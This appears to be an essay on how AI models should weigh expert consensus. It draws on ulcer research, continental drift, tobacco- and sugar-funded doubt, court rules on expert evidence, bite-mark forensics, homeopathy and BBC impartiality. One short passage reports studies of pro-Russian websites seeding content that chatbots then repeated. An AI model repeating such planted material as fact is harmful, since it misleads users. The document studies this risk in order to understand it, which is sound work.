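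A common practice isn't necessarily a consensus claim, either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had adopted many established practices long ago on little or no evidence. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of recommendations in the main US heart guidelines rested on the highest grade of evidence.

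To find out how often a real consensus fails, someone would have to list the claims that nearly all experts in several fields accepted in, say, 1970, and count how many turned out false. Without that count, any overall rate is a guess. The medical figures do support the narrower conclusion that doctors' usual practice is much weaker evidence for a treatment than many trials showing that it works.

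### A thousand challenges

Made-up numbers can show what is at stake in the choice. Suppose dissenters challenge 1,000 views that experts hold almost unanimously, and five of the challenges prove right. One assistant dismisses every challenge. Another treats every disputed question as open. A third treats a question as open only if the challenge shows promising signs, such as a result that other laboratories can check. Assume it picks out four of the five right challenges and 5% of the wrong ones.

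| Assistant | Right challenges dismissed | Wrong challenges treated as open | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses all | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Treats all as open | 0 | 995 | 995 |
| Looks for promising signs | 1 | 50 | 51 |

Dismissing everything gives by far the fewest errors, but the errors aren't equally costly. Let M be the harm from dismissing a right challenge and F the harm from treating a wrong one as open. Treating everything as open is better than dismissing everything only if

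5M > 995F

which means that M must be more than 199 times F. Ulcers might meet that condition, since an early mention of bacteria would have cost little and could have spared many people years of relapses. On vaccines and autism, F is large, because parents who think the question is open may leave their children unprotected.

The selective assistant makes ten times as many errors as the one that dismisses every challenge. It takes seriously four right challenges that the other dismisses, but also 50 wrong ones. It is still the better choice if M is more than 12.5 times F. Only about 7% of the challenges it takes seriously are right, so it should mention them without suggesting that they are likely to be right.

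These results depend heavily on the invented success rate. If 50 of the 1,000 challenges were right, treating them all as open would be the better policy whenever M was more than 19 times F. The calculation also assumes that an assistant must either dismiss a challenge or treat the question as open. An answer that states the consensus firmly and mentions a serious objection in one sentence reduces both kinds of harm.

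### Were these really failures of the rule?

Defenders of the rule can point out that experts made both corrections. Marshall and Warren were doctors, and most of the people who confirmed their theory were gastroenterologists and microbiologists. David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought Marshall's ideas were crazy but worth refuting, and eventually concluded that the bacterium is a major cause of stomach cancer. Geologists and geophysicists made the case for continental drift overwhelming.

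Both old views also probably lacked the 95% support that Vickers requires before he considers a claim safe. Drift had respected supporters in several countries, including Reginald Daly at Harvard. Even Chester Longwell of Yale, a longstanding opponent, wrote in 1926 that the theory promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas" (Oreskes 2011, *Plate tectonics*). Gastroenterologists knew that acid-reducing drugs didn't cure ulcers and couldn't explain why some people produced too much acid.

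The belief that the stomach is sterile is harder to explain away. A poll of doctors in 1980 might well have found 95% agreement with it, even though several researchers had already seen bacteria there. Most of the doctors would have been repeating what they learned as students. On Goldman's analysis, their votes would therefore have added little, but the poll would still have looked impressive. When nobody polled the experts before a reversal, a defender of the consensus test can always say afterward that the consensus was never solid enough to count.

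Critics can add that experts correct themselves only if somebody listens to the dissenters. After the Australian society turned Marshall down, he spoke at a workshop in Brussels, and microbiologists began finding the bacterium in their own patients. If they had first asked an assistant that left out fringe views, some might not have looked for it.

Nobody could have been sure in advance that Marshall or Wegener would turn out to be right. The astronomer Harold Jeffreys also held out against most of his colleagues, with strong mathematical arguments against plate tectonics. Corneliussen, in *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, quotes Oreskes's judgment that fifty years later Jeffreys had not been vindicated.

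### Answers that allow for a reversal

An assistant that can't predict which consensus will fall can still make its answers easier to correct. It can say when experts held the view, what evidence they had, and what result would change their minds. In 1986, for instance, it could have told a patient:

> Most specialists think ulcers come from too much stomach acid, mainly because drugs that reduce acid heal them. But the ulcers often come back, and nobody has fully explained why. In 1984, two Australian researchers reported finding a bacterium in most of the ulcer patients they examined. That doesn't prove it causes ulcers. If trials show that killing it stops ulcers from coming back, doctors will have to rethink the treatment. A trial is under way, so you could ask your doctor about it if your ulcer returns.

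This answer gives the mainstream view first and doesn't recommend an untested treatment. A patient who read it would have known what to look for when that trial's results appeared two years later.

The date of a consensus matters because models learn from old documents as well as new ones. NIH now opens its 1994 statement on ulcers with a warning that some of it is probably out of date and "at worst simply wrong". The panel declined to recommend treating *Helicobacter pylori* infection to prevent stomach cancer. Later that year, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the bacterium as a cause of cancer in humans. An assistant that quoted the panel on cancer without giving the date would mislead people.

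It isn't always possible to say what would overturn a view. In 1930, the obvious test of continental drift was to measure whether the continents were moving. But the plates move only 3 to 10 centimetres a year, too slowly for the surveying methods of the time to detect, so failing to find movement would have proved nothing. Nobody could have suggested looking for magnetic stripes on the sea floor, because nobody knew they existed. When an assistant names a test that could settle a question, it should also say whether anyone can carry it out yet.

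## Tobacco and sugar: doubt and agreement paid for by industry

The gastroenterologists who doubted Marshall and the geologists who mocked Wegener seem to have believed what they said. The American cigarette companies, by contrast, paid from 1954 to keep open the question of whether smoking causes cancer, while their own scientists found it harder and harder to doubt that it does. Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party creates or exaggerates to make a finding look unsettled. It is a problem for the expert-consensus rule because an assistant that looks for disagreement will find it even when an interested party has paid for it.

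### What researchers knew by the end of 1953

The historian Allan Brandt testified for the American government when it sued the tobacco companies. In the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, he relied partly on internal company files uncovered in earlier lawsuits. Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Over the same period, lung cancer went from almost unknown to common. But cars, asphalt roads and X-ray machines had also spread during those years, and doctors blamed each of them for the extra cases.

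In 1950, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain compared lung cancer patients with similar people who didn't have the disease. Both teams found that the patients were far more likely to be heavy smokers. Graham smoked heavily and had been sceptical at first. Patients might misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill then asked about 40,000 British doctors how much they smoked and tracked who fell ill. In December 1953, Wynder's team reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave many of them cancer.

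Three months earlier, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had called the link strong enough "to be considered proof within the everyday meaning of the word". Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds, had surveyed the research for the company in February and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

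### How the companies made the finding look disputed

On 14 December 1953, the heads of most of the big tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired John Hill of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The executives wanted a committee to publicise information about health. Hill thought a campaign that merely called the harm unproven would look self-interested, so he persuaded them to pay for research and to put "research" in the committee's name.

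The result was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the companies announced on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. The companies told smokers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with advisers who had no interest in the cigarette business. The industry archive at the University of California, San Francisco, keeps the text under the title *Jan. 4, 1954*.

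The first claim was true and the second was partly true. The third depended on a stricter meaning of "proof" than the journal's editor had used. A reader who checked the advertisement line by line might have found little that was plainly false, but would still have misunderstood the evidence.

The committee's first chairman was the retired president of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Its executive director came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. According to Brandt, the committee spent most of its research money on the basic biology of cancer, which had little bearing on whether cigarettes were dangerous. Scientists could do honest and useful work with these grants, but the companies could cite every grant as a sign that they were still looking for the answer. The companies' lawyers later helped choose which outside projects to fund, according to leaked documents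 described in *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995).

The gap between what scientists believed and what the companies told the public widened over time:

| Period | Independent researchers | Inside the companies | What the companies told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | At least five studies of patients link smoking to lung cancer | Teague finds that clinical studies tend to confirm the link | There is no proof |
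| 1956–59 | Experts convened by four US health organisations call smoking a cause "beyond reasonable doubt" | A Reynolds chemist finds eight compounds in smoke that cause cancer on mouse skin | The studies are only statistical |
| 1964–72 | The US Surgeon General's 1964 report names smoking as a cause of lung cancer | Executives discuss how to keep doubt alive | The question is still open |

In 1969, the last of these periods, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a document that SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* lists as nine pages of meeting materials. The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. SourceWatch also quotes Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, who in 1972 described a strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying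 it".

The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999. That October, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had broken civil racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She found one defendant, the small company Liggett, not liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She had made more than 4,000 findings of fact, and in a later *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, she recalled that the evidence had been "overwhelming". An appeals court upheld much of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

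By then, some companies were defending themselves against individual smokers by arguing almost the opposite, that smokers had known the risk, had chosen to take it and had only themselves to blame. The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), summarised this defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof".

### When did the experts agree?

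Brandt dates the consensus on smoking and cancer to the mid-1950s. Judge Kessler, who ruled for the side that called Brandt as a witness, dated it later. In the headings of her opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), she wrote that "no consensus had yet been reached" between 1953 and 1964, and that the Surgeon General's report then represented one. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* reports that Brandt himself told the court there had been "a group of skeptics".

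They were probably describing different groups of experts. Most of the researchers who studied the question had made up their minds by about 1957. Practising doctors, many of whom smoked, took longer. Proctor cites a 1960 poll in which only about a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. As with ulcers, an assistant's answer would have depended on which group it followed.

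A few of the sceptics were eminent. Ronald Fisher, who invented much of modern statistics, suggested that some people's genes might give them both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to develop lung cancer. He was also a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield of the US National Cancer Institute and five colleagues published a reply that addressed Fisher's argument on its merits.

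Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry the gene, then smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

(1 + (r − 1)s) / (1 + (r − 1)n)

A large study of Americans with government life insurance had found that regular cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. If a gene explained this difference and smoking did not, the gene would have to be more than ten times as common among smokers, because the ratio of the death rates is always less than the ratio of the shares of each group that carry the gene. If 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carried it, it would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 31. Nobody had found a gene remotely like this.

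An assistant in 1958 could reasonably have included a sentence on Fisher's argument. By 1960, it should have added the reply. Waiting for near-unanimity would have been a mistake in either year, because it would have rewarded the tobacco companies for delaying agreement.

### The sugar review of 1967

The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

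In the 1960s, researchers were debating whether dietary fat or sugar did more to cause heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, used the Sugar Research Foundation's letters to reconstruct its response. The foundation paid three Harvard nutritionists $6,500, or nearly $50,000 in 2016 money, to review the evidence. It also set the review's objective, supplied articles and saw drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967 without mentioning the payment, and did not begin to require such disclosures until 1984. The reviewers found fault with the studies that implicated sugar and recommended cutting fat. Kearns and colleagues argue that the reviewers judged the studies on sugar and the studies on fat by different standards.

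The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They pointed out that companies often funded nutrition research at the time, and that journals did not expect authors to disclose it. The Harvard researchers already thought fat was the main problem, as did many scientists who had no funding from the sugar industry. In their view, the payment can't explain why the field came to worry about fat, and the story of a conspiracy makes an ordinary scientific dispute look like a crime. Kearns and colleagues had acknowledged finding no direct evidence that the foundation wrote or changed the manuscript.

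Johns and Oppenheimer are persuasive about the field as a whole. But a sponsor can still bias the literature by finding respected researchers who sincerely agree with it and paying them to write an article that will be widely read. The tobacco companies used sceptics in much the same way.

Sugar is a harder case for the expert-consensus rule than tobacco. The tobacco companies paid for dissent, which an assistant can weigh against a large majority. But the sugar foundation paid for a mainstream review in a leading journal, the kind of source an assistant would use to find out what the majority thinks. If funders shape enough reviews like this, they create manufactured consensus, agreement that looks broader or more independent than it is.

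### How much difference funding makes

Anecdotes can't show how often funding affects results. The best general estimate comes from a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. For favourable conclusions, the risk ratio was 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.51. A risk ratio here is

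(share of sponsored studies with a favourable conclusion) / (share of other studies with one)

If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached conclusions that favoured the product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. That is a ratio of about 1.34, compared with 1.27 for the studies' results.

The ratio doesn't show why the results differ. A company may test its drug against a weak rival or leave bad results unpublished, but it may also decline to fund trials of drugs it expects to fail. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The review covers only drugs and devices, so the ratio may not hold for food or tobacco.

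A ratio of 1.34 is a reason to give sponsored studies less weight without ignoring them. In an invented example that matches this ratio, half of all drugs work. Independent studies favour 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, while sponsored studies favour 72% and 35%. One favourable independent study then raises the chance that a drug works from 50% to 75%, while one favourable sponsored study raises it to about 67%.

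Industry funding can have a far larger effect on conclusions in a field where one side pays for most of the doubt. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that it doesn't, compared with 10 of the other 75.

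### Models that learn from paid text

Of those 106 articles, 63% concluded that passive smoking was harmful and 37% didn't, which suggests that experts were divided. Without the articles by authors with industry ties, the split is 87% to 13%. A language model trained on all 106 could also get the wrong impression. The counts of climate papers in an earlier section have the same weakness in principle, but so few papers rejected human-caused warming that removing paid ones could hardly change the result.

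Later authors also repeat paid claims without the label. In late 2025, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a review from 2000 that had found the weedkiller glyphosate safe for people. Court documents had suggested that employees of Monsanto, which sold it, helped write the review without appearing as authors. Scientists and regulators had cited it for 25 years. A model has presumably read its conclusion in many later documents that never mention Monsanto, and removing the original from the training data would not remove those. (The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. It removes one reason for thinking it safe.)

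Interested parties can now also publish material aimed at chatbots. The best-documented attempts are political. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of only 5% with their own questions, and thought the problem arose mainly where reliable sources had published little. If they are right, a company would struggle to change chatbots' answers about smoking, but would have a much better chance with a new food additive or an obscure supplement, where its own material might be most of what has been published.

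### Telling bought disagreement from honest disagreement

Disclosure of funding is the most obvious clue, but it only works when authors tell the truth. In the 1980s, British American Tobacco secretly wrote reports on advertising bans that appeared under the name of the academic J. J. Boddewyn. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how he failed to disclose his ties to the industry in the reports of 1983 and 1986. A model that trusted disclosure statements would have counted both as independent. (The 2020 *Lancet* statement on Covid's origin, which a later section covers, raised a similar problem.)

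Checking whether authors are independent would have caught Boddewyn but not the problem with the tobacco committee's grants. Many of the scientists who took the grants had no wish to defend cigarettes, and their papers on cell biology were sound. The deception was in the choice of topics, so people can detect it only by looking at the whole programme and asking what research nobody was funding.

Anderson also proposed that laypeople check whether a person has a record of research in the relevant field. This test would exclude a paid marketing consultant who writes about lung disease. It is harder to apply to Fisher. His record in statistics was better than almost anyone's, and the dispute was largely about statistics, but he had not studied lung cancer patients as Doll and Hill had.

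An assistant could also check whether the same few people keep appearing, since more articles by the same people add little independent evidence. But this check would also count against new ideas, which start with a few people. In 1984, a search for doctors who blamed ulcers on bacteria would have turned up Marshall and Warren repeatedly.

These clues can also mislead in the other direction, because "they are paid" is an easy way to dismiss anyone. Drug companies fund many vaccine trials, and opponents of vaccines use this to reject the results. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 paper, traces links between the sugar industry and the promotion of fluoride in drinking water. Sugar companies had a motive, since fluoride offered a way to reduce tooth decay without people eating less sugar. But they would have had the same motive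 whether or not fluoride worked, so only studies of people's teeth and health can settle that question.

Industry funding is a reason to check a claim more carefully, and the most useful check is often to set aside the sponsored studies and see whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion. The case against smoking passes because hardly any of the evidence came from tobacco companies. The conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism also passes, because governments and universities paid for many of the large studies. This check doesn't work for many new drugs, because the manufacturer has often paid for every trial. In those cases, an assistant should report the trial results and say who paid for them.

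## Courts: a century of asking which experts count

An assistant that discounts paid experts still has to decide which other experts to count. American judges have had the same problem since 1923, when an appeals court in Washington, DC, made agreement among experts a condition for admitting scientific evidence. Whether evidence meets that condition depends on which experts the judge counts.

### The lie test in Frye

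In November 1920, someone shot Robert Brown, a doctor and insurance company president, in the front hall of his house in Washington. The following August, James Frye, a young man arrested over a robbery, confessed to the killing. He later said the confession was false.

*On Evidence* (Lepore, 2015) reconstructs the case from court archives. Frye's two inexperienced lawyers were taking an evening course taught by William Moulton Marston, a lawyer and psychologist who thought that changes in blood pressure revealed lying. In June 1922, Marston measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him in jail and concluded that he was telling the truth.

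The trial judge, Walter McCoy, refused to let the jury hear this. He said he had spent less than five minutes on Marston's papers and that his opinion of the science was "not worth the breath that utters it". Lepore thinks he was exaggerating, because he had noticed that one of the studies used hand-picked cases and had no control group. The jury found Frye guilty of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life in prison.

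Frye appealed, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the D.C. Circuit ruled that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court found that Marston's test did not yet have that standing among "physiological and psychological authorities". This is the excluding form of the expert-consensus rule, which a judge applies to decide what a jury may hear.

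The appeals judges were probably right about the test, but they didn't explain why those were the right authorities to ask. At the trial, one of Frye's lawyers had offered to show that the method was "generally known among experts of this class", presumably meaning people who worked on detecting lies. If the judges had counted only those people, Marston's test might well have passed.

### Polygraph examiners and psychologists

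The modern polygraph records breathing and sweating as well as blood pressure. Professional polygraph examiners generally vouch for the test, but research psychologists are much more doubtful. In 1997, the psychologists William Iacono and David Lykken published a survey of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, whose members study how mental states affect the body. Only about a third of respondents thought the most common polygraph technique had a sound theoretical basis, and most opposed using the results in court.

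In an earlier Gallup poll of the same society, about 60% called the polygraph useful when considered with other information. Someone could consistently give both answers, since a test can be somewhat informative and still too unreliable to convict anyone on. A chatbot that quoted either poll's result without the wording of the question would mislead people.

### Forensic dentists and bite marks

Dentists can reliably identify a dead body by comparing its teeth with dental records. Some forensic dentists also claimed they could match a bruise on a victim's skin to a suspect's front teeth, and courts accepted this for decades. In 1992, an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after a dentist matched his crooked teeth to a bite on the victim, and the judge sentenced him to death. A second jury convicted him in 1996, but DNA evidence cleared him in 2002.

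In 2016, PCAST, the council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, examined the evidence behind several forensic methods. It found few studies of bite-mark matching. In those studies, examiners typically made false matches more than 10% of the time, and sometimes far more often. Suppose a dentist has a 10% chance of wrongly matching each innocent person and compares a mark with the teeth of ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

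1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The same day, the Justice Department objected that PCAST had overlooked many published studies of forensic methods. The council searched the literature again and asked for more evidence, but did not change its conclusion about bite marks.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, then reviewed more than 400 sources. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022) tested three assumptions behind the method and found that the data supported none of them.

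The first is that everyone's front teeth are different. A much-cited 1984 study estimated that lower teeth alone could be arranged in six trillion ways, but it didn't test whether the positions of different teeth are related. If they are, some arrangements would be much more common than others. A 2011 study of 344 dental casts found similar sets of teeth more often than the earlier work implied.

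The second assumption is that skin records the differences accurately. When researchers pressed a dental stamp into volunteers' shoulders, the width of a tooth in the mark could be off by as much as 53.8%, depending on how the person held their arms.

The third is that examiners can interpret the marks. In one study, 39 analysts looked at 100 photographs and answered three basic questions about each, including whether the injury was a human bite. At least 90% of them agreed on all three answers for only 8% of the photographs. A poll of forensic dentists on whether their method worked could have shown a solid consensus without revealing any of this disagreement.

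Some of the earliest warnings came from within dentistry. In 1960, the British researcher Ron Fearnhead matched casts of teeth to bites in cheese, apples and chocolate, then found an unrelated cast that fitted just as well. He concluded that courts should never use tooth marks in skin to identify anyone.

NIST finalised the review in March 2023 with minor changes. Soon afterwards, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), an official forensic standards organisation told its dental subcommittee not to develop standards for comparing bite marks.

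Three groups of forensic dentists replied in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They pointed out that none of the reviewers was a forensic dentist, and argued that the reviewers had therefore drawn broader conclusions than the data supported. They said that the mistaken identifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the profession had since stopped attributing a bite to one individual. They accepted that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong.

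A statistician with no dental training can help design a test of how often dentists make mistakes when they examine bite marks, even though an outsider can misunderstand how they examine an injury. Mistakes are also possible under the newer practice, in which dentists only rule a suspect out or decline to do so. If skin distorts the bite mark enough, a dentist may wrongly rule out the person who left it.

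There seems to be no agreed count of wrongful convictions involving bite marks. AAFS says a campaign video attributed a count of 31 flawed cases to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, while the project's own website listed eight in April 2023. The smaller figure may cover only the project's clients.

### Daubert and Kumho

Federal courts had stopped treating general acceptance as decisive by then. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Lower courts had rejected their scientific evidence because other researchers did not generally accept the methods behind it. The justices ruled that federal judges must decide for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable, and suggested four things to consider:

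- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- how often the method gives a wrong answer
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

The children's experts gained nothing from the change, because the appeals court excluded them again under the new standard.

In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a fatal tyre blowout, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this duty to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists. It added that general acceptance within a discipline does not make testimony reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave the example of "astrology or necromancy".

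Most states now follow Daubert or something close to it. California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington still use versions of Frye. The District of Columbia, where the Frye rule began, dropped it in 2016. Florida did the same in 2019 and Maryland in 2020.

The two rules resemble two ways of instructing a chatbot. Under Frye, a judge defers to the field, while under Daubert, the judge weighs the evidence and treats the field's opinion as one part of it, much as Anthropic asks Claude to do. Daubert's approach works only if whoever weighs the evidence is good at it.

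Chief Justice Rehnquist (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, agreed that Frye no longer governed federal trials, but worried that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists. A survey of 400 state judges, which Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published in 2001, gave this worry some support. Only about one judge in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few understood error rates, though both factors were supposed to improve on Frye. Most judges did understand peer review and general acceptance.

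### Did the new rule change anything?

In 2005, the law professors Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested whether the choice between Frye and Daubert matters in practice. Defendants in injury cases can sometimes move a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one, where Daubert applies. If Daubert were stricter, defendants in Frye states should do this more often than defendants in Daubert states, to get the plaintiff's experts excluded. Cheng and Yoon found no such difference.

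But judges may have become stricter under both rules. A RAND study of 399 federal civil rulings found that judges examined expert evidence more closely after 1993 and, for several years, rejected more of it. Cheng and Yoon suggested that Daubert's main effect was to make judges everywhere more alert to bad science, which would explain both results.

Criminal cases, where a mistake can mean a life sentence, show less sign of this. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues studied almost 700 criminal appeals and found that courts admitted experts about as often after Daubert as before. Changing the written standard evidently wasn't enough to keep unreliable methods from juries.

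### Three checks for choosing the experts

The court cases suggest three checks that an AI developer could use to decide whose agreement to count.

**Does the field test its claim against known answers?** PCAST said that practitioners' confidence in their own method can't replace measured error rates. A field that fails this check can improve. In 1989, a New York court rejected DNA evidence because laboratories had no consistent rules for declaring a match. Scientists inside and outside forensics then developed better methods, and DNA from a single person became the most trusted forensic evidence.

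**Do outside methodologists agree that the tests are sound?** These are people such as statisticians and trial designers, who know how to test a claim but don't make their living from it. They can miss things that specialists know, so their criticism counts for more when they can point to a specific flaw. (Specialists can also dispute whose methods are relevant, as they did over airborne Covid.)

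**Does membership depend on accepting the claim?** One test is whether the profession would survive if the claim turned out to be false. Pharmacology would survive the failure of any one drug, but few people would train as polygraph examiners if they thought the polygraph didn't work. A claim can still be true when a profession depends on it. Virology depends on the existence of viruses, but the evidence for viruses doesn't come from polling virologists. When membership depends on the claim, a poll of members adds little, and the answer has to come from the other two checks.

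| Group and claim | Tested against known answers? | Outside methodologists agree? | Membership depends on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA analysts, on samples from one person | Yes, with very few chance matches | Yes | No |
| Forensic dentists, on matching bites in skin | Rarely, with many errors | No | Partly |
| Polygraph examiners, on detecting lies | Yes, but they dispute the error rates | Mostly not | Largely |

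Developers need to apply the checks to each claim separately. Forensic dentists are still the right people to ask about identifying a body from its teeth, even though they were poor judges of bite marks.

### Does homeopathy work?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether homeopathy works, and polls show that 98% of homeopaths, 25% of physicians and 2% of pharmacologists say it does. (These figures are invented.) Under the proportional form of the rule, the case for homeopathy would get 294 words of a 300-word answer if the chatbot used the poll of homeopaths, 75 if it used the poll of physicians, and 6 if it used the poll of pharmacologists.

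Homeopaths fail the third check, so their agreement carries little weight.

Physicians are free to reject homeopathy, but most have never tested it. A doctor who prescribes a homeopathic remedy for a cold will see the patient recover within about a week, as the patient would have without it. Physicians who have studied the trials are a better guide to whether it works than physicians in general.

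Pharmacologists know why the remedies are unlikely to work. A common strength, 30C, means diluting a substance a hundredfold thirty times, or by a factor of 10⁶⁰. Even a mole of the original substance, which contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, would leave an expected

6 × 10²³ / 10⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷

molecules if all of it went into one batch. In practice, the remedy contains none of the substance.

Homeopaths can object that pharmacologists are trained to assume a drug must contain an active substance to have an effect, and so reject homeopathy in advance. The objection has some force against a poll of pharmacologists, but not against a controlled trial. If patients who took the remedy recovered more often than those who took a placebo, a good trial would show it even if no one could explain why.

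The most relevant experts are therefore the people who assess such trials, whatever their profession. In 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed 176 studies and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any health condition. A chatbot can answer that homeopathy works no better than a placebo, and add that many people feel better after taking it, because most minor illnesses pass and an attentive consultation can be comforting. If the user has a serious illness, the chatbot should also warn against using homeopathy instead of effective treatment.

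## Broadcasters and Wikipedia: giving views their due weight

British broadcasters work under a rule that requires "due" impartiality, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors follow a similar rule about "due weight". Both rules resemble the proportional form of the expert-consensus rule. British broadcasters have argued for twenty years, mostly over climate change, about whether to put people who deny a scientific finding on air and who should answer them. The editor of a morning radio programme may have an hour to decide, whereas a judge decides whether to admit an expert after written arguments and often a hearing.

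### What "due" means

Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, defines impartiality in *Section five* of its Broadcasting Code as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or include every argument.

News programmes must be duly accurate and duly impartial on any subject. Phone-ins, documentaries and discussion shows need to be duly impartial only on political or industrial controversies and current public policy. Their presenters can give opinions if the programme, or a linked series, adequately represents other views. On major controversies, broadcasters must include a wide range of significant views and give each its due weight.

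Ofcom therefore has to decide whether a scientific claim is a matter of controversy. Its *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) suggests considering whether science has established the claim, and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it. It gives the scientific principles behind human-caused warming as an example of a broadly settled issue. Programmes don't always need to include a view that contradicts established fact, but the impartiality rules still apply to climate policy, even when Parliament has a settled position on it.

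Political parties are an odd group to consult about a scientific finding. If a large party began to deny that humans are warming the planet, a broadcaster could argue that the question was open again, even though the evidence had not changed.

The BBC's editorial guidelines also use the idea of due weight, under which minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus.

### The BBC and Lord Lawson

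In 2011, the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science*, with a report by the geneticist Steve Jones. Chemistry World reports that Jones praised most of the output but found that an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". According to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage*, he criticised reports that presented the existence of climate change as a contest between two equally valid views. The BBC agreed to appoint a science editor and later ran seminars for staff.

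Ponsford (2014), in *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*, reports that Jones said in March 2014 that the BBC was still making the same mistakes. Earlier that year, Radio 4's *Today* programme had set the climate scientist Brian Hoskins against Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who had founded a climate-sceptic lobby group, the Global Warming Policy Foundation. The BBC later accepted that the discussion had given a misleading impression of the evidence, according to Pidcock (2014) in *BBC upholds complaint over Today Programme Nigel Lawson interview*.

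*Today* interviewed Lawson again on 10 August 2017, this time without a scientist to answer him. He said that the average world temperature had fallen slightly over the past ten years, and that "all the experts", including the IPCC, accepted that there had been no increase in extreme weather. The next morning, a Met Office scientist told the programme that the claim about cooling was untrue.

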